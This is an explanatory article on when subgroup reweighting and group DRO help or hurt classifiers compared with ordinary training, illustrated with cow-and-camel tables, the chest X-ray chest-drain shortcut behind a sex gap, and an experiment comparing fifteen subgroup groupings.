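# When group-based bias mitigation does worse than ordinary training

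## Ordinary training, reweighting, and what counts as worse

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "disease" or "no disease" for an X-ray, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Developers train it on labeled examples and usually judge it by the share of new examples it gets right. A model can be right on 97% of all test images but on fewer than two thirds of the images in one small part of the data. When that part is a group of people, such as women with a disease or patients of one hospital, the low accuracy is a problem of fairness as well as reliability.

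Many methods that try to repair this start by dividing the training data into subgroups and giving some of them more influence. This often works very well, but sometimes the resulting model is no better than one trained the ordinary way, and sometimes it is worse. Telling these outcomes apart takes some care, because one model can be better than another on one reasonable measure and worse on a different one.

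### Ordinary training and its weak spot

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The ordinary procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f the model and ℓ the loss. Every example has the same weight, so, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out, large subgroups have more effect on the result than small ones. Sorting the sum by subgroup makes this explicit. If n(g) is the number of examples in subgroup g and L(g) the average loss on them, the same objective reads:

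minimise Σ (n(g)/n) · L(g)

In ordinary training, a subgroup with 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight. A subgroup is a part of the data whose members share an attribute, a label or both. A grouping is one way of dividing the data into subgroups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, use one subgroup for each combination of label and attribute.

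A subgroup's small size alone need not hurt it. If one rule fits everyone, the model learns it from the majority and the minority benefits too. Problems start when an easier rule works for the majority but not for the minority. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ from them. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but misses cows on a beach, because it had learned to rely on the grass. Another is a pneumonia detector that did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. An association that holds in training but fails in use is called a spurious correlation.

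The standard test bed is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their model trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 97.0% average accuracy but only 63.7% worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Newer networks still show a gap. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions, gives 87.5% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 73.9% on the worst group.

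### Three ways to change the weights

Reweighting means giving examples from some subgroups more influence in training, either by multiplying their loss or by drawing them more often. The simplest version gives each of the k subgroups equal weight, whatever its size. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write this objective, which they call resampling, as:

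minimise Σ (1/k) · L(g)

In practice, the training program draws each batch so that all subgroups appear equally often. A cruder variant, subsampling, discards examples from the larger subgroups until every subgroup is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet Idrissi and colleagues found that it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, against 85.5% for ERM on the full data.

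Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) drops the average over subgroups and minimises the largest of the subgroup losses:

minimise the maximum over g of L(g)

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as a search over weighted mixtures of the subgroups that emphasizes those with high loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each subgroup and alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. It raises each subgroup's weight according to its current loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. When it updates the model, it takes larger steps on examples from heavily weighted subgroups. Once the loss on the worst subgroup falls below that on another, weight begins to shift to the other. The weights therefore depend on the model's current errors and are not set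 in advance.

Joint balancing aims at the correlation itself. Call the label Y and the attribute Z. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, define it as multiplying the training distribution by:

P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y,Z)

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of label and attribute would have if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1. This makes label and attribute statistically independent in the reweighted data. The fairness toolkit AIF360 has a function for this kind of weighting, so a developer can apply it in a few lines of code without first looking closely at the data.

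All of these amount to training for a different data distribution. Sagawa and colleagues state formally that minimising a weighted loss on one distribution is the same as minimising an unweighted loss on another, in which each example's share is proportional to its old share times its weight. For instance, giving each subgroup equal total weight is the same as ordinary training on a distribution in which all the subgroups are equally common.

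### A table of 1,000 images

Suppose a training set holds 500 images of cows, 450 on grass and 50 on sand, and 500 images of camels, 50 on grass and 450 on sand. The weight of a single image under each scheme is as follows.

| Cell | Images | ERM | Equal weight per background | Equal weight per (label, background) | Joint balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
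| Cow on sand | 50 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Camel on sand | 450 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| *Cows as a share of grass images, after weighting* | | *90%* | *90%* | *50%* | *50%* |

Weighting by background changes nothing here, since each background already has 500 images. It would not help if the backgrounds were unequal either. With 700 grass images and 300 sand images, it would reduce grass's share of the total weight, but every grass image would get the same weight, whether it showed a cow or a camel. The weighted fraction of grass images that show a cow would stay the same, so grass would predict "cow" as well as before. Alloula and colleagues calculated the equivalent for a data set with eight cells and found that weighting by the shortcut attribute alone brought the training data no closer to unbiased data.

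Balancing the labels alone does not make label and attribute independent either, and it can unbalance the attribute. In a small example from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of the data has the positive label. All of the positives and a third of the negatives have the attribute, so half of the data has it. Giving the two labels equal weight raises that share to two thirds.

Weighting by the combination of label and background does break the link. Each cell now counts as 250 images (450 × 0.56 and 50 × 5), so each cow on sand counts as much as nine cows on grass. Joint balancing gives the same weights, 0.25/0.45 and 0.25/0.05, but only because this table is so symmetrical. With 180 cows on grass, 20 cows on sand, 120 camels on grass and 680 camels on sand, equal weight per cell again makes each cell count as 250, so cows go from a fifth of the data to half. Joint balancing instead makes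 the cells count as 60, 140, 240 and 560, so cows remain a fifth of the data and become a fifth of the images on each background. The formula removes any difference in prevalence (the share of a subgroup that truly has the positive label), whether the difference is spurious or real.

Group DRO has no fixed column in the table because its weights change during training. If the subgroups are the two backgrounds, a model that relies on grass is wrong on 50 of 500 images in each, so the two losses are equal and the weights stay the same. If the subgroups are the four cells, the same model is right on every image in the two large cells and wrong on every image in the two small ones, so group DRO shifts weight to the small cells until relying on grass no longer lowers the loss. If it shifts too much weight, the opposite rule (grass means camel) starts to lower the loss, the large cells become the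 worst, and group DRO shifts weight back to them. If the four cells are about equally difficult, each should end with about a quarter of the weight.

The intended benefit follows from the last row of the table. Under ERM, the rule "grass means cow" is right on 900 of the 1,000 images, and a network can memorise the other 100. Idrissi and colleagues observed this in a toy problem with a large shortcut feature, a smaller reliable feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. The ERM model used the shortcut for the majority and the noise to memorise the minority, which does not help on new minority examples. After subsampling to equal cells, the model relied on the reliable feature. With equal cells in the cow table, the grass rule is right half the time, so only features of the animal can reduce the loss. The gains on real benchmarks can be large. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group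 accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% with equal weight per subgroup and to 91.4% with group DRO. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a rise from 57.3% to 80.8%, with a loss of one to two points on the majority subgroups, though from a single training run.

Reweighting only works if each group has some examples, however. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, there would be no cows on sand or camels on grass to give more weight to. ERM doesn't solve this problem either. When *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* made the Waterbirds correlation perfect, the fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy on its worst group fell to 18.7%.

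### Worse than doing nothing

"Doing nothing" means ERM on the unweighted data. Whether a reweighted model is worse depends first on the target distribution, the data the model is meant to work on. Here are invented accuracies for two models in the cows and camels example.

| | Ordinary training | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 98% | 90% |
| Cow on sand | 50% | 84% |
| Camel on grass | 60% | 86% |
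| Camel on sand | 98% | 90% |
| *Average, cells as common as in training* | *93.7%* | *89.5%* |
| *Average, cells equally common* | *76.5%* | *87.5%* |
| *Worst-group accuracy* | *50%* | *84%* |
| *Gap between best and worst cell* | *48 points* | *6 points* |

The ordinary model is the better choice for a farm whose animals appear in the same settings as in the training images. It would make 63 mistakes per 1,000 images there, compared with 105 for the reweighted model. The reweighted model would make fewer mistakes if the two unusual cells, in equal numbers, made up more than about 21% of the images in use. Whether mitigation helped therefore depends on where the model will be used.

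The same thing happens in real experiments. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, using images where the colour of a patch of noise largely predicted the label. The network was right on 93.7% of new images of that kind, but on only 71.7% when colour and label were unrelated. Testing only on the first kind of image would have favoured models that relied on colour. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved a related result. They showed that methods that try to remove subgroup information from a model's internal features face fundamental limits when the evaluation data come from the same distribution as the training data.

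The choice of measure matters just as much. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that group DRO has a higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (74.5% against 41.7%) but a lower average accuracy (78.9% against 88.6%). Papers also calculate the average in different ways. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each subgroup by its share of the training data, which favours ERM. *Rank2Replace* (2026) instead reports an average over groups, and on Waterbirds this is higher for group DRO (75.6%) than for ERM (68.9%). Sagawa and colleagues used the usual kind of average, which was lower for group DRO (93.5%) than for ERM (97.0%).

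Gaps between subgroups are the most misleading measure, because a gap also closes when the better-off subgroup gets worse (levelling down). Overall accuracy may not reveal this. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) applied the joint balancing formula to simulated patients. The gap in missed cases narrowed and overall accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a point, but one group, a minority with a truly higher rate of the condition, had about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Somebody has to decide whose errors count and whether to trust the recorded labels. If the records undercount one group's cases, as they may when its members are screened less often, a rise in that group's predicted risk could be a correction.

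Reported results for the ERM baseline vary widely. On Waterbirds, the works already named give it worst-group accuracies of 37.1%, 57.3%, 63.7%, 69.1% and 85.5%. Differences in networks, data splits and tuning probably explain most of this variation. The highest figure comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. That choice uses subgroup labels, and without them their ERM models lost 15.6 points on average across four benchmarks. A method that adds two or three points to a carefully tuned baseline can therefore seem far more effective when compared with a carelessly tuned one.

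"Mitigation failed" can mean either that a method did not help or that it did harm. A method fails to help when its result differs from that of ERM by no more than repeated runs differ from each other, and it does harm when its result is worse by more than that. A failure to help suggests that the weights did not affect the bias mechanism, the process that makes the model underperform on a subgroup, as with weighting by background above. For a method to do harm, the weights must also have removed something that helped the model. One experiment can show both outcomes. Sagawa and colleagues gave equal weight to the subgroups of MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut to the label "contradiction". Average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on each figure, which is a small but real harm. Worst-group accuracy fell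 by the same amount, from 66.4% to 64.8%, but with a standard deviation of 1.6 points on each figure, so the data support only a failure to help. When Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own tuning, the reweighted model scored two points higher than ERM on the worst group.

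## Chest X-rays: balancing by sex when the cause was a chest drain

Chest X-ray classifiers are a real case where changing the subgroup weights did not affect the mechanism behind the bias. The classifiers did better on one sex than the other, even when trained on equal numbers of men and women, and researchers took about four years to find a likely reason. The case centres on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on the X-ray.

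### The gap that balancing left

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100%. It mainly used the NIH collection, which has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and labels for 14 diseases, and checked the results on CheXpert. Men and women contributed equal numbers of cases of each disease, and each experiment ran on 20 random splits of the data. The paper measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

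Balancing the training data by sex helped somewhat. Performance fell for whichever sex was missing from the data, and the network still did significantly worse on the minority sex with a 25% share than with an even split. A network trained on an even split did about as well on men as one trained only on men, and the same held for women. But balancing did not make performance equal, because for some diseases the network did worse on one sex even when it had trained only on that sex.

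Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, looked for the reason. One possible cause was breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray. They trained a separate classifier for each disease on NIH and on CheXpert, using training sets with 0, 50 or 100% women, and repeated this on ten splits. Each test set had equal numbers of men and women. They used one image per patient because a few patients had many (up to 184 in NIH) and could have dominated the training. Where possible, they chose an image with a positive label, since the software that extracts labels from radiology reports sometimes labels "no change from previous" as "no finding".

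On NIH, men had the higher AUC for pneumothorax at every ratio of men to women in the training data, including when the network had trained only on women. On CheXpert, the gap reversed. Anatomy is a poor explanation, because both collections contain American X-rays. Weng and colleagues also cropped away the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever collection the network had trained on. Something about the NIH test images seemed to matter more than the training data.

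This rules out any scheme that weights images by sex alone, including the 50% mixture. Such a scheme amounts to choosing a share of women between 0 and 100%, and on NIH the gap had the same direction at both ends and in the middle. Ordinary training was also already close to balanced. Women account for 43.5% of the NIH images, so equal weighting would multiply the weight of each woman's image by only 1.15 and each man's by 0.88.

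### Finding the drain

Earlier studies had already found that networks detect pneumothorax less well when there is no chest drain. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH dataset and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern on CheXpert, with AUCs of 0.85 with a drain and 0.77 without. The cases without a drain are the more urgent ones, since an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening and a drained one is usually benign.

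Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, connected the drains to the gap between men and women. They used slice discovery, a family of methods that search for sets of images on which a model does badly, without anyone having to name the sets beforehand. Their version has four steps:

1. *Embed.* Run each image through the classifier and keep the numbers from its second-to-last layer, which are all that the final layer has to work with.
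2. *Reduce.* Insert a small extra layer that compresses these to 128 numbers, and train only that layer on the original task. The compressed version then keeps mostly what matters for the prediction.
3. *Cluster.* Fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the images as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Do this separately for images with and without the disease, and use a statistical criterion that penalises extra clusters to decide how many there should be.
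4. *Rank.* Compute each cluster's Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 or 0. Resample the images in each cluster to see how uncertain its score is, and pick out the clusters that are reliably worst and best.

A person then has to work out what the images in these clusters have in common. The result is a hypothesis about a cause, which needs a separate test.

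For pneumothorax, the best and worst clusters differed in how many patients had drains. The classifier was also more confident of pneumothorax whenever a drain was present, in both sexes and both collections, and whether or not the patient had the disease. Its Brier scores were worst for patients who had pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without pneumothorax. (One sentence in the paper gives the pattern in the clusters the other way round. This is probably a slip, since it conflicts with these scores.)

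Drains were not equally common in men and women. Olesen and colleagues report these shares among the images with drain labels:

| | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures can also explain the reversal. A crude rule that predicts pneumothorax exactly when there is a drain has an AUC of ½ + (a − b)/2, where a is the share of patients with pneumothorax who have a drain and b is the same share among patients without pneumothorax. On CheXpert this gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because among patients without the disease, more of the men have a drain. A real network also uses the lungs, but to the extent that it relies on drains, it should do better on women in CheXpert. On NIH, the known difference is among patients with pneumothorax.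 More of the men have a drain, so a network that relies on drains should do better on men. The NIH images without pneumothorax had no drain labels, so b is unknown. If b were the same for both sexes, the crude rule's AUC would be about 0.03 higher for men.

Olesen and colleagues compared AUCs for men and women on two kinds of CheXpert test set. The AUCs differed significantly when drains were as common in each sex as they naturally are (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). The researchers conclude that reliance on drains caused a large part of the gap.

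If so, the drain produced the disparity between the sexes, which explains why balancing by sex could not work. In the CheXpert figures, a drain is 2.2 times as common among men with pneumothorax as among men without it, and the ratio for women is 3.4. Weighting by sex changes the proportions of men and women, but a drain remains a useful clue to pneumothorax whatever those proportions are. To change that, the weights would have to distinguish between patients with and without drains, as Alloula and colleagues later confirmed in a controlled experiment modelled on this case. A lower AUC for women on NIH may therefore mean that more of the women were in the situation where the network performs badly, rather than that it performs worse on women than on men in the same situation.

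Olesen and colleagues repeated the search for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and found a shortcut they hadn't known about. They checked 100 random images from each of the best and worst clusters for visible ECG cables. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The classifier had evidently learned to associate cables with atelectasis. This shortcut might explain the sex gap for atelectasis too, but they did not run the balanced comparison that would test it.

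### How well the explanation holds up

The balanced comparison used CheXpert, so applying its explanation to the NIH gap, in which men did better at every ratio, is an extrapolation. A non-significant difference is also weaker evidence than a measured difference of zero, particularly as only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels.

Two data science students with no experience of medical images made the CheXpert drain labels, discarding images on which they could not agree. For NIH, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) report in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* that two team members without medical training labelled 3,709 pneumothorax images and kept the 3,543 where both were certain. There is some evidence that this worked, since a drain detector trained on their labels had an AUC of about 0.90 on held-out labels from a radiologist. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues,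 using a radiologist's labels for a different part of the same collection, found drains in 80% of pneumothorax cases, compared with fewer than half here. That discrepancy is much larger than the seven-point difference between the sexes. Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using such labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

The best and worst clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. These diseases could make some X-rays harder to read, which is another possible explanation for the gap. Olesen and colleagues acknowledge this but did not pursue it because balancing the drains already seemed to remove most of the gap.

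In an older study, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used test sets in which either all or none of the pneumothorax patients had a drain, and no other patients had one. Men and women in these sets could not differ in how often they had drains, yet the AUCs were higher for women overall. If drains were the only cause of the gap between the sexes, the AUCs should have been about equal. The sets were small, with 600 images each, and the study did not test the difference between the sexes for significance, so the result is a reason to expect a second cause but not to rule out drains.

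Later work is compatible with the drain account but does not settle it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on medical images and text. For pneumothorax on NIH, they found no notable difference in performance between men and women, and only a small one between patients with drains (0.840) and without (0.812). If drains cause the sex gap, a model that relies less on them should have a smaller gap, which fits both findings. However, the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from another network, and three of the five images they inspected had a drain despite a "no drain" label.

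Two other recent papers give only averages over several diseases. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports a sex gap of 0.001 to 0.003 in AUC on NIH. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network did better on men in NIH, CheXpert and PadChest, a Spanish collection. These averages provide little evidence about pneumothorax, because Weng and colleagues found that the direction of the gap depends on the disease, so opposite gaps can cancel out.

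None of this evidence shows that balancing by sex did harm. In Larrazabal and colleagues' experiments, no training set did better than the evenly mixed one for either sex. Balancing did not reduce the part of the gap that did not come from representation.

### Choosing a remedy after finding the cause

If the drain is the problem, the images can be grouped by drain instead of by sex, as Kina and Petersen (2026) did with CheXpert in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. In their training data, 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.995 on test cases that followed this pattern and 0.23 on those that broke it. The 0.23 means the network usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain.

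Their most effective remedy for this network left it as it was and corrected its scores afterwards. The idea is that a well-trained model learns a different starting probability for each group, because pneumothorax really is more common among patients with drains in the training data. The correction moves both groups to the same prevalence. With r for the original score, π for the prevalence in the patient's group and π* for the common prevalence, the corrected score r′ satisfies:

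r′/(1 − r′) = r/(1 − r) × [π*/(1 − π*)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without have the disease, and both groups are adjusted to a common prevalence of 50%. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and 0.25 for one without then both become 0.5, because each score reflects only whether the patient has a drain. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on reweighted validation data.

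The AUC on the cases that broke the pattern rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network had evidently learned something about lungs as well. But the AUC on the cases that followed the pattern fell from 0.995 to 0.73, and those cases would be the majority in any hospital that resembled the training data. The correction also requires knowing at the time of use whether the patient has a drain. The test set had only 100 images. There are no results by sex, so it is still unknown whether removing the reliance on drains also closes the gap between men and women.

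Often nobody has labelled the relevant feature. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried using discovered clusters as groups instead. Their classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) had almost the same accuracy on men (88%) and women (87%), but its accuracy across 15 discovered clusters ranged from 61% to 92%. One of the worst clusters contained many patients with pacemakers. When they trained with group DRO, grouping by membership of that cluster, balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is encouraging, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, and they did not compare this with grouping by sex.

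Slice discovery can also miss the cause. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation in images, so clusters built from a network's internal features may not reveal faults such as noise or blur. They instead clustered X-rays by how coarse or fine the image detail was. AUC varied more between these clusters than between random clusters with the same sizes and label proportions, sometimes nearly twice as much.

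The fullest comparison of generic and cause-based remedies uses heart scans. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, trained networks to outline parts of the heart on MRI scans from 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people. Earlier work by members of the team had traced part of the resulting bias to image areas outside the heart, so they compared the usual remedies, like those tested in the medical imaging benchmark MEDFAIR, with cropping the images around the heart. One network located the heart and a second outlined it in the cropped image. The table gives the median Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1.

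| | White, same source | Black, same source | White, another hospital | Black, another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.886 | 0.879 |
| Oversampling Black subjects | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.872 |
| Weighting the loss | 0.891 | 0.831 | | |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 | | |
| Cropping | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.920 |

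Oversampling worked very well on data from the same source. Black subjects made up only 0.4% of the training set, so under-representation was part of the problem, as it never was for women in NIH. Weighting the loss is meant to achieve the same balance, but it left both groups scoring below ordinary training, a small harm. Oversampling no longer helped at the other hospital, where there was little to repair because ordinary training showed no significant gap among the 84 patients. Cropping, which had failed on the chest X-rays because it removed the breasts but not the drains, raised the scores of both groups in both places.

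## One shortcut and fifteen groupings: the experiment on subgroup choice

In the X-ray case, researchers had to work out the cause of the gap after the fact, and some doubt about the drain remains. Alloula and colleagues instead built a bias of the same general kind into four data sets, so that they knew its cause, and then trained models with many different groupings to see which ones removed it. They found that the choice of grouping largely decides whether a method helps, and concluded that a bad choice can make a model do worse than ordinary training would. The evidence for the first finding is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker than it looks, partly because of how they built the data.

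### A bias with a known cause

Every example in the experiment has three yes-or-no properties. The label Y is what the model has to predict. The attribute A is a shortcut that matches Y in 87.5% of the training examples. The attribute S doesn't help predict Y on its own, because half of each S group has the positive label. But S affects how reliable the shortcut is, since A matches Y in 95% of the examples with S = 0 and 80% of those with S = 1. In the chest X-rays, sex had a similar relation to the drain.

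The researchers selected or coloured examples to give each training and validation set these proportions. They also built a test set in which all eight combinations of Y, A and S are equally common, so the shortcut is right only half the time. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) on the biased validation set and the unbiased test set, and the accuracy gap between the two S groups. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and CivilComments is a collection of online comments.

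| Data set | Label Y | Shortcut A | Bystander S | Accuracy, biased → unbiased | S gap in points, biased → unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Even or odd | Black or white background | Red or green digit | 94.3% → 69.8% | 5.2 → 19.4 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lung | Pacemaker | Sex | 89.8% → 65.9% | 11.6 → 5.2 |
| CelebA | Blonde hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 95.4% → 86.5% | 2.9 → 0.9 |
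| CivilComments | Toxic | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 88.6% → 72.6% | 9.5 → 0.6 |

A developer would normally see only the biased data, where the gaps point to the wrong attribute. In all four data sets, the gap between the S groups is larger than the gap between the A groups, which is at most 5.8 points. This is because a model that used only A would still be right for 95% of one S group and 80% of the other, a gap of 15 points. The obvious response would be to rebalance by S, or by S and the label together.

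On the unbiased data, that model would be right half the time in both S groups, so a gap there suggests that the network relies on A more in one group than the other. Such a gap appeared with the digits and to some extent with the X-rays. In CelebA and CivilComments, the gap on unbiased data was smaller than its standard deviation over repeated runs, so a mitigation method had hardly any disparity to reduce.

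### What each grouping achieved

Alloula and colleagues tested four methods. Two are the reweighting methods from the first section, resampling to equal subgroup sizes and group DRO. The other two change the model rather than the weighting of examples. DomainInd uses one network for all subgroups but gives each subgroup its own output layer. CFair trains the network's internal features so that a second network cannot use them to predict an example's subgroup, given its label.

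For the two reweighting methods they tried 15 groupings:

- each single attribute (A, Y and S)
- the combinations (A,Y), (S,Y) and (Y,S,A)
- two groups, one of the examples that follow the shortcut and one of those that break it
- the (A,Y) and (S,Y) groups with each group split at random into two, giving eight
- four completely random groups
- the (A,Y) groups with 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% of the group labels wrong

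The other two methods used 12 groupings, which excluded those based on Y. The researchers averaged each result over three random seeds. They report a total of 306 models, but all the combinations they describe, with three seeds each, would come to 648.

The best groupings raised AUC on the unbiased test set by more than 0.07, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08, or by up to 0.14 for CFair on the digits with S groups. The pattern was similar across data sets. For the reweighting methods, groupings that separated examples following the shortcut from examples breaking it improved on ERM, and groupings that mixed the two tended to do worse. A 2024 workshop abstract, *On Optimal Subgroups for Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, had already reported that group DRO "completely fails" on a toy image task when its subgroups mix the two kinds of example.

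The next table shows how well the models did on the worse-off S group, averaged over the four data sets and the two reweighting methods. The figures after ± are standard deviations over seeds.

| Grouping used in training | Accuracy on the worse S group | Gap between S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% ± 2.5 | 6.4 ± 4.5 |
| S | 69.4% ± 2.4 | 7.2 ± 3.9 |
| (S,Y) | 69.9% ± 1.6 | 7.4 ± 2.6 |
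| (S,Y), split into eight | 70.0% ± 2.1 | 7.2 ± 3.2 |
| A | 69.6% ± 1.9 | 7.4 ± 3.4 |
| Y | 69.6% ± 2.2 | 7.7 ± 3.7 |
| Random | 69.3% ± 2.0 | 7.5 ± 3.5 |
| (A,Y) | 77.9% ± 2.0 | 3.2 ± 3.0 |
| (A,Y), split into eight | 77.8% ± 2.2 | 4.1 ± 3.2 |
| Follows or breaks the shortcut | 77.2% ± 2.0 | 4.0 ± 3.0 |
| (A,Y), half the group labels wrong | 74.1% ± 1.6 | 5.6 ± 2.9 |
| (Y,S,A) | 79.2% ± 1.3 | 2.0 ± 2.2 |

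The accuracies fall into two clusters. Every grouping that doesn't capture the link between A and Y has accuracy within about a point of ERM, while the groupings that capture it with clean labels gain about seven to nine points. The gaps are less informative, because their standard deviations are large and the digits alone account for about three quarters of ERM's average gap.

The effect of grouping by A alone depended heavily on the details of the method. It did not help resampling or group DRO, for the reason the table of cows and camels illustrated. For DomainInd, A was the best grouping and raised AUC on the X-rays by 0.07. DomainInd gives each A group its own output layer, and the shortcut never varies within a group, so the layer cannot use it to tell examples apart.

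### Why the shortcut's groups close the bystander's gap

Performance was more equal across the two S groups when the mitigation did not use S. This is surprising because the usual advice is to protect a group by using it in the mitigation. On some data sets, the worse-performing S group scored up to 21 points higher with (A,Y) groups than with groups based on S, and the gap between the two S groups was up to ten times smaller.

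The eight cells come in pairs of equal size (for example, Y = 0 with A = 0 and Y = 1 with A = 1), so the table has four rows, one for each pair. Each figure is the share of the data in one cell of the pair.

| | Training data | After (A,Y) weighting | After (Y,S,A) weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, follows the shortcut | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
| S = 0, breaks it | 1.25% | 5.00% | 12.5% |
| S = 1, follows the shortcut | 20.00% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
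| S = 1, breaks it | 5.00% | 20.00% | 12.5% |
| *Shortcut holds, within S = 0* | *95%* | *73%* | *50%* |
| *Shortcut holds, within S = 1* | *80%* | *36%* | *50%* |
| *Share of the data with S = 0* | *50%* | *37%* | *50%* |

Weighting by S leaves the shortcut as useful as before, just as weighting by sex did with the chest drain, because the shortcut still holds for 95% of one group and 80% of the other. Weighting by (S,Y) fails for the same reason, since the percentages are also 95 and 80 within each label. Weighting by (A,Y) changes these percentages by giving examples that break the shortcut four times their usual weight and examples that follow it 0.57 times, which makes A a poor predictor of Y in both S groups. The disparity between the S groups came from the shortcut, so it shrinks when the shortcut becomes less useful.

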